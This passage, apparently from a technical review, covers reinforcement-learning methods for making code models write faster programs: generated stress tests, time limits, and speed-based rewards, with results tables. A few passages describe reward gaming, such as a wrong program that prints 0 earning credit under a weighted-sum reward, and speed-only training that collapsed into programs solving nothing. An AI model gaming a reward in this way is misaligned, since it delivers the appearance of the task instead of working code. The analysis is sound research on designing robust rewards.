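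The expert solutions are not a neutral standard either, because Ma and colleagues kept only changes that had measurably sped up a library. In every case, an expert had already found a gain. The benchmark excludes developers' many failed attempts to speed up code.

In the SWE-fficiency runs, when agents fell short of the expert, they typically stopped after 30 to 50 actions, although they could have taken 100. Ma and colleagues describe this as accepting the first measurable speedup instead of looking for a larger one. This does look like a product of training, since a model that had earned full reward for any passing program might well behave this way. But a model that had run out of ideas might also stop early, and the transcripts of one finished model aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

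Most of these benchmarks also include explicit instructions to optimise for speed, so they measure what a model can do when given that instruction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made all 32 programs on Accelerate Bench faster, but it might still write a slow loop for a user who asks only for a working function. A weaker model could score badly on the same benchmark and still choose a sensible algorithm for everyday work, where the largest speedups seldom matter.

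## How should tests and time limits be set so that slow programs fail?

The most direct remedy is to keep the pass-or-fail reward and change only the tests and the time limit. The tests need an input on which a slow program takes much longer than an efficient one, and the time limit must fall between their running times. The newer test collections mostly get such inputs from generator programs written by a language model.

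### From a problem statement to a stress test

To build tests, people usually write input generators, discard inputs that break the problem's rules, run trusted solutions to find the right outputs, and keep the tests that separate good programs from bad ones.

Wang and colleagues built CodeContests+ largely in this way. Their model reads the problem, lists mistakes that contestants might make, and writes a generator whose settings control the size and shape of the input. For the pair-counting problem, the settings might include the length of the list and whether its numbers are random, sorted or all equal. The generator computes its random seed from the command that runs it, so the same command produces the same test on any machine. *Solvita* (2026) describes a more recent system for contest programming that uses a similar method. Under its instructions, a generator must not always print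 one fixed test, and should produce inputs with several different structures.

A second program, the validator, checks each input against the constraints in the problem statement, for example that a list has its stated length. When an input breaks a rule, the validator reports which one, and the model revises the generator. The validator may be wrong, so Wang and colleagues check that it accepts the sample inputs printed in the problem. This catches a validator that is too strict but not one that overlooks a constraint, so a few invalid tests still get through. *AutoCode* (2025) argues that a pipeline needs both a validator and a generator because the validator keeps correct programs from failing on malformed data, and varied generators catch incorrect or inefficient programs.

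The expected outputs come from human solutions, not from the model. *HARDTESTGEN*, which produced the HardTests collection of 26,600 problems, runs up to eight human solutions per problem and accepts the outputs if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Chambon and colleagues require at least two solutions to agree on all 15 inputs from a generator. Some problems have more than one right answer (about a quarter of those on Codeforces, according to Wang and colleagues), so two correct programs may print different outputs. Wang and colleagues have the model write a third program, a checker, to judge these answers, while Chambon and colleagues remove ambiguous problems.

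The final step matters most for speed, and it needs programs whose quality is already known. A developer could take an efficient solution and a brute-force one, both logically correct, time them on every candidate input, and keep the inputs on which the brute-force program takes many times longer. Contest archives contain suitable programs, since a verdict of "time limit exceeded" marks a program as slow. The published pipelines only approximate this method. Chambon and colleagues select problems for DMC-Optim, their rebuilt version of CodeContests, if correct human solutions differ enough in running time, but they do not require each test to fail a known slow program.

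None of this is expensive. The *HARDTESTGEN* researchers paid an average of 23 cents per problem for GPT-4o to write the generators, validators and checkers, or about $6,000 for a collection of that size.

### Why a large input may not be enough

A large random input can fail to expose a slow program, as with the Java sorting function mentioned earlier. *HARDTESTGEN* gives an example with a tree, a structure in which every node except the root has one parent. The task is to add up the distances from every node to the root. A naive program walks from each node to the root separately, so its work grows with the depth of the tree. A random tree with 100,000 nodes is typically only a few dozen levels deep, so the program needs at most a few million steps. If the nodes form one long chain, it needs about five billion steps, which take 50 seconds at 100 million steps a second. A generator that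 only draws random trees will almost never produce a chain.

To catch slow programs, *HARDTESTGEN* has the model describe several flawed solutions, such as brute-force ones, work out when each would fail or exceed the time limit, and write a generator for each such case. The researchers call the generated tests "hacking" inputs, after the contest practice of submitting a test that breaks a rival's program.

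They tested these inputs on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. With only short inputs written directly by GPT-4o, 42.4% of the programs that passed were correct. Adding generated random inputs raised this to 64.7%, and adding the hacking inputs raised it to 79.2%. The share of correct programs that passed barely changed, from 92.3% to 91.7%. On human submissions, the hacking inputs raised the share of passing programs that were correct only from 76.8% to 79.1%. The researchers suggest that weaker programmers write more programs that are correct but slow. Timeouts made up 30.0% of the failures among programs from their three models, compared with 14.9% among human ones.

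Models are worse at writing tests that expose slow programs than tests that expose wrong ones. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) scored 15 models on exposing faulty programs. GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% on programs that gave wrong answers but only 20.9% on programs that exceeded the time limit, and all the other models also did worse on the slow programs. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

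Another approach is to search for demanding inputs by trial and error. *TRACE* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark in which models translate programs between C++, Java and Python. In each round, GPT-4o writes nine input generators for a problem, and each runs three times. The researchers run the reference solutions on the resulting inputs and keep the five inputs that take the longest and the five that use the most memory. The next prompt includes two of the best generators so far, with their measured time and memory use, so that the model can try to write more demanding ones. The search ends after five rounds, or earlier if a round brings no improvement.

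The final stress tests take 8.9 times as long as the original tests, 0.80 seconds compared with 0.09. In one example, two translations of a program that finds greatest common divisors both took 0.02 seconds on small tests. On a pair of ten-digit numbers, one still took 0.02 seconds, but the other took 11.20 seconds. In the slow translation, the model CodeLlama had moved one operation out of a loop, which removed the shortcut that made the original program fast.

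The search looks for inputs that are slow for the reference solution, so it can miss inputs that are slow only for inefficient programs. In the tree problem, an efficient solution takes about the same time on a chain as on any other tree of that size. The search would therefore find large trees but would be unlikely to favor chains. Starting from the slow program, as in *HARDTESTGEN*, avoids this problem.

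RobustTests, the method in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, also starts from bad programs, but it targets logical errors. A model writes many faulty solutions, and the researchers keep those that pass some of the existing tests but not all. They show these to the model, ask for inputs that break them, and keep a new test only if at least one faulty program fails it. They then group tests that catch the same programs and pick examples from every group, which leaves about 200 varied tests per problem. A slow program that passes all the existing tests never enters the pool, so the method can't use it to build a stress test. RobustTests can therefore add to a suite that already catches slow programs, but it is unlikely to fix a suite that misses them.

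### How well the new tests sort programs

The table shows how well each collection separates good programs from bad ones, and how models trained on it performed.

| Collection | Sorting of good and bad programs | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | Accepts at least 90% of good programs and rejects at least 90% of bad ones on almost twice as many problems as CodeContests | 34.0% of hard problems, compared with 32.9% using CodeContests |
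| HardTests | Accepts 91.7% of good programs; 79.2% of accepted programs are good | 39.4%, compared with 37.0% using TACO |
| DMC-Optim | Accepts 90.0% of good programs and rejects 97.9% of bad ones | 46.9%, compared with 43.5% using the original tests |
| RobustTests | Scores 7% higher than CodeContests+ on a measure of how many kinds of fault the tests expose | 68.4%, compared with 65.4% using CodeContests+ |
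| TRACE | Stress tests take 8.9 times as long as the original tests | No training; it is a benchmark |

The rows are not comparable because each group used different problems, programs and models. The DMC-Optim sorting figures come from a sample of 257 problems. They cover the added correctness tests before filtering and exclude the stress tests.

The figures for sorting good programs from bad are also weak evidence of how well a suite catches slow ones, because a bad program may be either wrong or slow. A suite could reject most bad programs and still accept most of the slow ones. The hacking inputs in *HARDTESTGEN* come closest to testing speed directly, but they catch wrong answers as well as timeouts.

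The training results have a similar problem. The original CodeContests tests reject nearly all correct programs on more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems that Wang and colleagues checked, so a model trained with CodeContests+ could improve simply because its correct programs now earn a reward. The HardTests evaluation had only 105 problems, so the 2.5-point lead over TACO amounts to two or three problems. The untrained model scored 38.5%, and training on TACO's tests appeared to make it slightly worse.

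RobustTests changes the reward as well as the tests. A program that passes every test gets 1.1, one that passes none gets −0.1, and any other gets a tenth of the share of tests it passes. A slow program that passes 84% of the tests would therefore get 0.084, rather than the 0.84 it would get if the reward equaled the share passed. With an ordinary reward, the model still solved 67.8% of the problems, so most of the gain came from the tests.

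The same study trained Qwen3-32B on several competing test suites. The scores were 65.3% with HardTests, 65.4% with CodeContests+ and 65.8% with inputs that a model had written directly. The suites with generated large inputs did no better than the one without, at least in this group's versions of the methods. The large inputs may still have reduced slow code, because large tests also left the solve rate unchanged in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Their accidental comparison of CodeContests with CodeContests+ is better evidence of the effect on slow code, because they counted resource-limit failures directly and found nearly half as many with the generated suite.

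### Choosing a limit for two languages

Even a good stress test needs a suitable time limit. The limit is harder to choose when models may write in several languages, because an inefficient algorithm in a fast language can finish sooner than an efficient one in a slow language.

Suppose the limit for the pair-counting problem should again accept an efficient Python program and reject a brute-force C++ one. To be safe, assume a high speed for C++, a billion simple steps a second, and a low one for Python, 10 million. The efficient program takes about n·log n + n steps and the brute-force one about n²/2.

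| Numbers in the list | Efficient Python | Brute-force C++ | Limits that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0011 seconds | 0.0005 seconds | none |
| 20,000 | 0.03 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.03 to 0.2 seconds |
| 200,000 | 0.37 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.37 to 20 seconds |

With 1,000 numbers, the brute-force program is faster, so any time limit that rejects it also rejects the efficient one. The two are equally fast at about 2,450 numbers. With 20,000 numbers, a limit can reject only the brute-force program, but small delays in the sandbox could lead to the wrong verdict.

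With 200,000 numbers, a limit of two seconds works well. It gives the Python program about five times as long as it needs, and the brute-force program would take 20 seconds. Even if the C++ compiler optimized the brute-force program to make eight comparisons at once, it would take 2.5 seconds and still fail.

The same procedure works for other problems. The developer times the slowest solution that should pass and the fastest one that should fail. If the first is slower, or only slightly faster, the test needs a larger input rather than a different limit. If the problem's constraints don't allow a larger input, or the two algorithms differ in speed by only a small factor, no single limit will work for both languages, and each needs its own. Training in one language avoids this problem. Chambon and colleagues use only Python, and the *HARDTESTGEN* training runs used only C++.

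### What tighter limits did to a 7B model

Chambon and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on time limits. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B under many combinations of tests and limits, then ranked its correct programs against human ones, using the same method as for their correctness-only runs. The percentages below are shares of all attempts, and a program that times out on the stress tests can still count as correct.

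| Training condition | Correct | Correct and in the faster half | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Extra correctness tests | 46.7% | 19.8% | 8.7% |
| Extra correctness tests and stress tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| With a 2-second limit | 46.6% | 22.1% | 10.6% |
| With a 0.5-second limit | 47.3% | 29.4% | 17.5% |

Adding tests without tightening the limit had little effect on speed. The share of attempts that were correct and in the faster half rose from 18.0% to 20.6%, and most of that rise came with the correctness tests alone. A two-second limit raised the share to 22.1%, but repeated runs suggest that differences under about two points mean little, so this limit may have added nothing. A half-second limit raised it to 29.4% without reducing correctness. The best result for any reward tested on this model, including rewards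 that rank programs by speed, was 31.3%.

The two-second limit was too generous partly because correct human solutions nearly always finished the stress tests in under 1.3 seconds, so it rejects only programs that are much slower than these. A half-second limit also rejects many moderately slow programs. The half-second limit is specific to these tests, and it would have rejected very little on the original tests, which run much faster.

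The researchers also tried selecting tests by how long human solutions took to run on them, on average. Keeping only tests below 0.1 seconds left the share in the faster half at 20.2%, while keeping those below two seconds raised it to 29.2%. They ran the remaining tests under a matching time limit, so the effects of the filter and the limit cannot be separated. Filtering tests by length gave a similar pattern, and the share rose from 20.0% with a cap of 1,000 characters to 28.6% with a cap of 10 million. A developer who drops long or slow tests to save computing time loses most of the benefit.

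### Limits based on human solutions

A fixed time limit applies equally to easy and hard problems. One alternative is to base each test's limit on the running times of good human solutions, which Chambon and colleagues tried in two ways.

In the first, they ranked the human solutions to a problem by overall speed, took the fastest 80%, 50% or 20%, and set each test's limit at the slowest time in that group. With the fastest 80%, the model did about as well as with the half-second limit, with 45.0% of attempts correct and 29.3% also in the faster half. With the fastest 20%, those figures fell to 39.2% and 26.6%. With the fastest 50%, the share in the faster half was only 23.6%, lower than with either of the other groups, so strictness alone does not explain the results.

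The second method ranked human running times separately for each test, and a program passed a test only if it was about as fast as the fastest 30%, 50% or 80% of human solutions. Correctness fell much further, to between 31.0% and 35.5% after 5,000 steps, compared with 42.9% at the same point in the run that kept tests below two seconds. The researchers stopped these runs early because in too many groups every rollout received the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from.

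The second rule is so strict that it can fail good programs almost by chance. Suppose nearly every human solution takes between 18 and 22 milliseconds. The rule might set the limit at 19 milliseconds, so small differences in running time would decide whether a good program passes. The first rule is less strict because a program only has to be as fast as the slowest member of a good group.

Even moderate limits can reduce correctness on other models. On their larger models, Chambon and colleagues used the two-second filter with its matching limit, but not the half-second limit. With the filter, 48.2% of Qwen 2.5 32B's attempts were correct, compared with 60.0% when the researchers only added tests. The share in the faster half rose slightly, from 28.7% to 31.2%. CWM 32B's correctness fell by only one point, from 71.5% to 70.5%, and its share in the faster half rose from 35.6% to 49.1%. The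 7B model also did a little worse on LiveCodeBench, where it solved 44.2% after training on the original tests, 41.1% with the two-second filter and 39.7% with limits from the best 80% of human solutions. That evaluation had no time limit, so faster code did not score higher.

Stress tests also lengthened training by about 25% overall, and the share of batches that the 7B run skipped because they gave no training signal rose from 25% to 28%. Tight time limits also require a machine on which other programs don't slow down the one being timed. Wang and colleagues built a system that gives each program two processor cores to itself while it runs and uses 25,000 cores in total.

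### Tests that reject good programs

Making tests harder can also cause good programs to fail. A test may contain an invalid input, or one so large that even an efficient program runs out of time. Professional problem setters make such mistakes too. Wang and colleagues mention an incorrect test in the 2007 world finals of the main university programming contest.

If a faulty test rejects every program, all rollouts score 0 and the problem only wastes computing time. A faulty test does more damage if it rejects one correct method and accepts another. Suppose a problem states that values go up to a million, but one test contains a value of a billion. A program that counts values in a table with a million entries is correct under the stated limit but crashes on this test, while a program that sorts the list passes. If eight of 16 rollouts use the table and all fail, and the other eight use sorting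 and four pass, the advantages add up to −2 for the table and +2 for sorting. Training then moves the model away from the table and towards sorting, even though all the table programs were correct and only half the sorting programs were.

Chen and colleagues suspect that something like this stalled learning in the experiment described earlier, in which they added problems with faulty tests. They did not check which algorithms the model had stopped using, so the stall is better established than their explanation for it.

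To detect faulty tests, a developer can run programs that a contest judge has already accepted. If a new test rejects many of them, something is wrong, but it may be the programs. Chambon and colleagues examined several such cases by hand:

- On problem 103, the new tests caught 26 bad programs that the old tests had accepted, and only three supposedly good programs failed. The researchers judged that these three really had bugs.
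- On problem 77, the share of bad programs that passed fell from 20% to 3%, but a fifth of the good ones failed too. They kept the problem because it seemed to be a hard one with details that the old tests had missed.
- On problem 67, the new inputs were so demanding that most correct programs timed out. The tests did catch a bad program, but they were useless for checking correctness.
- On problems 86 and 97, the new inputs broke the problem's rules, so correct programs failed on cases they were never meant to handle.
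- On problem 88, the new tests rejected most of the good programs, and removing a few tests did not help. The researchers dropped the problem.

The unfiltered new tests rejected more than a tenth of the good programs on 53 of the 257 problems in the sample, and more than half on 20 of those 53.

Chambon and colleagues therefore filter the tests by how often good programs time out on them. They remove a correctness test if more than 20% of good programs time out on it, but they allow up to 90% for a stress test, because it may be meant to cause timeouts. The 90% threshold would be dangerous under an all-or-nothing reward, since a single test on which 85% of good programs time out would deny those programs any reward. For the two-second filter, they reduce this danger by letting a program time out on up to a tenth of the stress tests and still earn the full reward.

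Filtering can shrink a collection of problems a lot. Chambon and colleagues started with 12,275 problems and kept 2,723, of which only 1,302 showed enough variation in running time for their experiments. Chen and colleagues were left with 8,520 problems after excluding, among others, every problem that DeepSeek-R1 failed in all eight attempts. That rule removes problems with broken tests, but it also removes very hard ones with sound tests. Chambon and colleagues warn of the same bias in their own filters, since discarding every problem on which new tests reject many programs may leave mostly easy ones whose original tests were already adequate.

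## Can speed itself be part of the reward?

A pass-or-fail reward gives no extra credit for running faster than the time limit requires. Developers who want faster code can time each correct program and make the reward depend on its running time.

### A bonus for lower running time

The obvious way to reward speed is to give a correct program a higher reward the lower its average running time. Chambon and colleagues tried this on Qwen 2.5 7B with two formulas, one linear in running time and one logarithmic. As before, the percentages are shares of all attempts, and the speed columns show how correct programs rank among human solutions.

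| Tests | Reward | Correct | Correct and in the faster half | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Pass or fail | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Original | Linear bonus | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
| Original | Logarithmic bonus | 43.2% | 18.0% | 8.3% |
| With stress tests | Pass or fail | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| With stress tests | Linear bonus | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| With stress tests | Logarithmic bonus | 42.5% | 21.2% | 11.1% |

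On the original tests, any effect of the bonus was within the variation between repeated runs, which is about two points. With stress tests, the bonus lowered correctness by about four points and raised the share in the faster half by about one point, which could be chance. The gain among the fastest 30% is slightly more convincing because both formulas produced it.

The original tests are too short for a speed bonus to work. Suppose, as an invented example, that a wrong program earns −1 and a correct one earns 1 minus a tenth of its average running time in seconds. A correct program that takes 0.088 seconds, the average on these tests, earns 0.9912, and one that is twice as fast earns 0.9956. The difference is 0.0044, compared with almost 2 between a right and a wrong program. A 50-millisecond delay in the sandbox would change the reward by 0.005, which is more than the effect of doubling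 the program's speed.

Stress tests make the differences in running time larger but create a problem of scale. A linear bonus rewards cutting six seconds to three far more than cutting 0.2 seconds to 0.1, although both programs became twice as fast. A logarithmic bonus rewards both equally but did no better than the linear one, so scale is probably not the main problem.

### Ranking against human solutions

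A more successful measure compares each program with human solutions to the same problem. On each stress test, Chambon and colleagues rank the program's running time against the human times as a percentile, from 0% for the fastest to 100% for the slowest. They average these percentiles over the tests and count the program as fast if the average is below a chosen threshold, such as 30%.

Suppose a program's percentiles on three tests are 10%, 20% and 45%. The average is 25%, so the program meets a 30% threshold. Under the separate limits for each test described earlier, the third result would count as a timeout. Averaging lets a program make up for a weak result on one test with strong results on the others.

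However, averages can bunch together when different solutions do well on different tests. Suppose three human solutions each come first on one test, second on another and last on the third. All three average 50%, so none would meet a mark of 30%, even though no solution is better overall. A leaderboard avoids this by ranking a program's average against the averages of the human solutions. The speed columns in these tables use the leaderboard. When the leaderboard is used as a reward, though, a program already in first place gains nothing by becoming faster.

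The mark has to be fairly strict to help much. With a mark of 80%, 22.9% of the 7B model's attempts were correct and in the faster half, only slightly more than with stress tests alone. That share rose to 30.5% with a mark of 50% and to 31.3% with a mark of 30%. Correctness was 46.2% in all three runs.

### Five ways to combine speed with correctness

A measure of speed still needs a rule for combining it with correctness. Chambon and colleagues compared five:

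- Speed only: the reward ignores whether the answers are right.
- Separate tasks: the model trains on correctness and on speed as two tasks, so each advantage reflects only one of them.
- Weighted sum: the reward adds points for correctness to points for speed.
- Gate: a wrong program gets the lowest reward, and only correct programs can earn credit for speed.
- Single pass mark: a program must be both correct and fast to earn anything, and all others get the same low reward.

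A reward that adds a score for correctness to a score for speed can reward fast but wrong code. Suppose a program gets half a point for being correct and half a point for being fast. A program that prints 0 for every input then gets 0.5, the same as a correct but slow brute-force program.

This matters most on hard problems. In the earlier group, six of eight brute-force programs were correct and all eight attempts at an efficient method were wrong. The correct slow programs and the wrong fast ones earn 0.5 each, and the two incorrect brute-force programs earn nothing, so the average reward is 0.4375. Each wrong fast program therefore has the same advantage as a correct slow one, +0.0625, and training reinforces both equally.

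The next table gives the sum of advantages for the efficient method under each reward, with all rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive number means that training moves the model towards the efficient method, and a negative number means that it moves the model towards brute force. Under the gate, a correct slow program earns 0.5 and a correct fast one earns 1. (Separate tasks are missing because they have no single reward.)

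| Reward | 3 of 8 efficient programs correct | None correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| Speed only | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Weighted sum | +1.25 | +0.5 |
| Gate | 0 | −1.5 |
| Single pass mark | +1.5 | 0 |

The weighted sum favours the efficient method even when every efficient program is wrong. The gate never rewards a wrong program, but its half point for correct slow code keeps some of the incentive to use brute force. The single pass mark removes that incentive, though the model learns nothing when no program is both correct and fast.

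### What the comparison found

These are the results for the 7B model after 10,000 steps, with a percentile mark of 30% as the test of speed:

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the faster half | Share of correct programs in the faster half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, with stress tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 44% |
| Speed only | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Separate tasks | 30.3% | 21.8% | 72% |
| Weighted sum | 35.8% | 25.4% | 71% |
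| Gate | 47.6% | 29.8% | 63% |
| Single pass mark | 46.2% | 31.3% | 68% |

When speed was the only goal, the model stopped solving problems altogether. This is unsurprising because a program that does nothing finishes sooner than any real solution.

Training on the weighted sum scored 11 points lower on correctness than pass-or-fail training on the same tests. It produced fewer correct programs than the single pass mark did, and they were about as fast. Training on separate tasks did even worse than the weighted sum.

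The gate and the single pass mark both kept correctness close to its original level. They differed by only 1.5 points in the faster half, which could be noise. When Chambon and colleagues measured speed with the two-second filter instead of the ranking, the single pass mark scored 29.2% and the gate 26.1%. This may be because correct but slow programs still earn some credit under a gate, as in the small example above.

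A yes-or-no speed test worked better than finer measures of speed. Under a gate, the yes-or-no test put 29.8% of attempts in the faster half, compared with 27.5% for a reward with several speed grades and 24.3% for a continuous reward. Narrowing the range of rewards reserved for speed lowered the continuous reward's figure to 21.4%. The researchers think coarse grades filter out some of the noise in the timings.

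The model also seems to have found fast solutions to more problems, rather than only writing them more often for problems where it already could. With ten attempts per problem, it wrote at least one correct solution in the faster half for 56.1% of problems, compared with 47.2% after pass-or-fail training with stress tests.

But a plain time limit did almost as well. The half-second limit described earlier put 29.4% of attempts in the faster half, and ranking's lead of 1.9 points is within the usual variation between runs. For this model, the main advantage of ranking may be that developers don't have to find the right time limit. Ranking does require a pool of timed human solutions for every problem, but it lengthened training by less than 5% compared with running the same stress tests without it.

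### Larger models

On the 32B models, ranking brought larger gains in speed, but the single pass mark cost one of them some correctness:

| Reward | Qwen 2.5 32B: correct | Correct and in the faster half | CWM 32B: correct | Correct and in the faster half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, original tests | 54.8% | 21.1% | 69.8% | 30.7% |
| Pass or fail, with stress tests | 60.0% | 28.7% | 71.5% | 35.6% |
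| Ranking, gate with several speed grades | 59.6% | 36.3% | 70.1% | 46.6% |
| Ranking, single pass mark | 55.7% | 39.6% | 70.2% | 50.4% |

Chambon and colleagues emphasize that correctness did not fall below the level reached with the original tests. The fairer baseline for judging the reward is pass-or-fail training with the same stress tests. Against that baseline, the single pass mark lowered Qwen 2.5 32B's correctness by 4.3 points. The gate barely lowered it and still gave most of the speed gain, so it may be the better choice for that model.

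A weighted sum hurt CWM 32B much less than the 7B model. Of CWM's attempts, 68.3% were correct and 49.9% were both correct and in the faster half. CWM already solves most of the problems, so perhaps wrong but fast programs are too rare in its groups to matter much.

The effect of a speed reward is clearest over the course of training Qwen 2.5 32B. With correctness-only training on the original tests, the share of correct attempts rose from 49.2% at step 1,000 to 54.8% at step 10,000, while the share that were both correct and in the faster half fell from 22.2% to 21.1%. Among correct programs, the share in the faster half fell from 45% to 39%. This is some of the most direct evidence that correctness-only training can make a model's correct programs slower on average, although the model may just write slower code on the newly solved problems. With ranking and a single pass mark, correctness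 rose from 46.1% to 55.7% over the same steps, and the share that were both correct and in the faster half rose from 23.4% to 39.6%.

### Transfer to LiveCodeBench

The speed gain carried over to LiveCodeBench. The table shows how often, excluding ties, each model's median passing program was faster than its correctness-only counterpart.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 32B | CWM 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
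| Pass or fail, with stress tests | 62.1% | 72.5% | 69.3% |
| Ranking, single pass mark | 68.5% | 72.9% | 82.9% |

For Qwen 2.5 32B, better tests alone brought nearly the whole gain by this measure. For CWM, the speed reward added a good deal.

The models trained with ranking solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems than those trained only for correctness on the original tests. The share solved fell from 44.2% to 40.6% for the 7B model, from 52.7% to 49.1% for Qwen 2.5 32B and from 56.4% to 53.9% for CWM. CWM's loss was largest on hard problems, from 29.8% to 25.8%. Training with stress tests but no speed reward had already lowered CWM's share on hard problems to 26.9%, so most of that loss came with the stress tests.

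### What kind of speed the model learned

Chambon and colleagues also examined how the programs had become faster. For each test problem, they took the fastest of 20 attempts by each of two models, CWM trained with ranking and CWM trained only for correctness. One of the two programs was clearly faster on 224 problems, and the model trained with ranking wrote the faster one on 200 of these. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B then compared the programs, and its answers were consistent enough to classify 174 pairs.

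In 47% of those pairs, the code from the model trained with ranking was faster because it read input or printed output more efficiently. In another 34%, the gain came from small savings, such as avoiding temporary copies or leaving a loop early. Only 13% of the pairs involved a running time that grows more slowly with the input, as happens when an efficient algorithm replaces brute force. The fastest human solutions had this kind of advantage over the correctness-only model's code in 22% of pairs.

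The true share of algorithmic improvements may be higher, because they are probably harder for a judge to recognise and may be more common among the unclassified pairs. Even so, a better rank among human solutions is weak evidence that a model has stopped writing brute-force solutions, because many of its gains came from improvements that would also speed up a brute-force program.

### Measuring the gap to an expert

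Reinforcement learning from performance feedback (RLPF) needs only two reference programs per task instead of a pool of human solutions. Jing and colleagues use the baseline and the expert's program from each PerfCodeBench task.

Let T_b be the baseline's running time, T_e the expert's and T_c the time of the model's correct program. The main part of the reward is the share of the gap that the program closes:

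G = (T_b − T_c) / (T_b − T_e), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

A program that beats the baseline earns a bonus of 0.16, and one that at least matches the expert earns another 0.10. Every correct program gets at least 0.15, so its reward is

R = max(0.15, G + 0.16·[T_c < T_b] + 0.10·[T_c ≤ T_e]),

where each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

Failed programs earn small rewards that depend on how far they get. Suppose the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's program takes 2:

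| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No program in the response | −0.05 |
| Program does not compile | 0 |
| Program compiles but does not run successfully | 0.05 |
| Program runs but gives a wrong answer | 0.10 |
| Correct in 12 seconds | 0.15 |
| Correct in 9 seconds | 0.125 + 0.16 = 0.285 |
| Correct in 4 seconds | 0.75 + 0.16 = 0.91 |
| Correct in 2 seconds or less | 1 + 0.16 + 0.10 = 1.26 |

This is a gate with finely graded speed credit. The rewards for failures let the model learn from groups with no correct program, which would teach it nothing under a pass-or-fail reward. Such groups would be common because the untrained model failed most tasks. If three programs in a group of eight fail to compile and the other five give wrong answers, the average reward is 0.0625, so the five have a small positive advantage and the three a small negative one.

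Suppose that in a group of eight programs, two do not compile, two give wrong answers, two are correct copies of the baseline, and two are correct and take 4 seconds and 2 seconds. The average reward is about 0.33. Each copy of the baseline has an advantage of about −0.18, so training makes these copies less likely even though they are correct. With a correctness-only reward of 1 or 0, each copy's advantage would be +0.5.

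These rewards also favor taking risks. Copying the baseline always earns 0.15. An ambitious rewrite that matches the expert with probability p, and otherwise gives a wrong answer, has an expected reward of 0.10 + 1.16p, which is higher than 0.15 whenever p exceeds about 4%. This strong incentive to experiment may help a model learn, but a user would probably not want working code replaced by a rewrite that fails 19 times in 20.

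### What RLPF achieved

After training, the model solved far more tasks and closed an average of 38.6% of the gap to the expert, up from 8.1%, counting failures as zero. Programs that beat the baseline were a median of 4.77 times as fast. Compared with the correctness-only version of the model, RLPF gained 34 tasks and lost 20, so the pressure for speed probably hurt it on some tasks.

Jing and colleagues then removed parts of the reward one at a time. They also trained one version rewarded only for running time and another that used programs written by GPT-5.4 instead of the expert's.

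| Reward | Tasks solved | Average gap closed, all tasks | Correct programs no faster than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RLPF | 54.6% | 38.6% | 15.0% |
| Without the bonus for beating the baseline | 40.5% | 25.4% | 21.0% |
| Without the bonus for matching the expert | 39.9% | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Without the ordered rewards for failures | 39.5% | 24.2% | 21.5% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 24.7% | 16.4% |
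| GPT-5.4's programs as the reference | 50.3% | 36.5% | 14.9% |

Removing any part of the reward reduced the number of solved tasks, but the drops are suspiciously similar. Without the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert, the model solved 45 fewer tasks, nearly the same drop as when all the guidance for failed programs was removed. It is hard to see why such a small bonus for very fast code would matter so much for correctness. All three reduced versions also solved fewer tasks than the correctness-only model, which has none of these parts and solved 50.0%.

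One possible explanation is that the full version's single run was lucky, and the researchers say the results cannot establish that every component is necessary. The comparison supports RLPF as a whole better than it supports any single part.

The version that used GPT-5.4's programs did almost as well as the full version, which is useful because few tasks come with an expert's solution. This version works only where the stronger model produces a correct program, and it cannot reward improvements beyond that program.

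Much less of the benefit carried over to other problems. On EffiBench-X, a benchmark with no tasks in common with the training data, Jing and colleagues compared running times on the problems that both the trained and the untrained model solved. The trained model's solutions were 3.9% faster on average (geometric mean), and it had the faster solution on 57.9% of these problems. Correctness hardly changed, and they did not establish that the difference in speed is statistically significant.

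The EffiBench-X result is far below the 4.77-fold speedup on PerfCodeBench, but the two use different baselines. The PerfCodeBench figure is relative to unoptimised code, while the EffiBench-X figure is relative to code from the untrained model, which may already be reasonably fast. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that training on one family of optimisation tasks will make a model's code much faster everywhere.

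### Improving a program over several rounds

*Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) used a speed reward to train a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to improve programs over repeated rounds. The model receives a problem, an existing program and that program's measured time and memory use, then writes a new version. A sandbox measures the new version, and the better of the two programs goes into the next round. In the first round, the model writes a program from scratch.

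The reward has three parts:

R = 0.2 × format + 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × speed.

The format part is 1 or −1. The correctness part is 1 for repairing a failing program, 0.5 for keeping a passing one correct, −0.5 for leaving a failing one broken and −1 for breaking a passing one. When the goal is to reduce running time, the speed part is tanh((T_old − T_new)/T_old), where tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

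Chambon and colleagues describe this as an additive reward, which fits the formula. But according to the training details, the speed part is zero when the new program fails its tests, so in effect a program must pass its tests to earn any reward for speed.

Suppose the old program passes in 4 seconds and every response has the right format. Returning it unchanged earns 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45. A correct version that takes 1 second earns about 0.64, and a broken one earns −0.30. Attempting this fourfold speedup therefore raises the expected reward only if it succeeds more than about 80% of the time, so this reward encourages far less risk-taking than RLPF does.

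After training and ten rounds of improvement, the model solved 61.7% of 300 LeetCode problems, compared with 28.0% for the original model. On average, its programs ran faster than 45.2% of human solutions, up from 12.4%. Some of the improvement came from the sandbox's measurements, which the model used while solving the test problems. When Du and colleagues withheld them, its programs beat an average of 34.2% of human solutions on running time after four rounds, instead of 40.8%.

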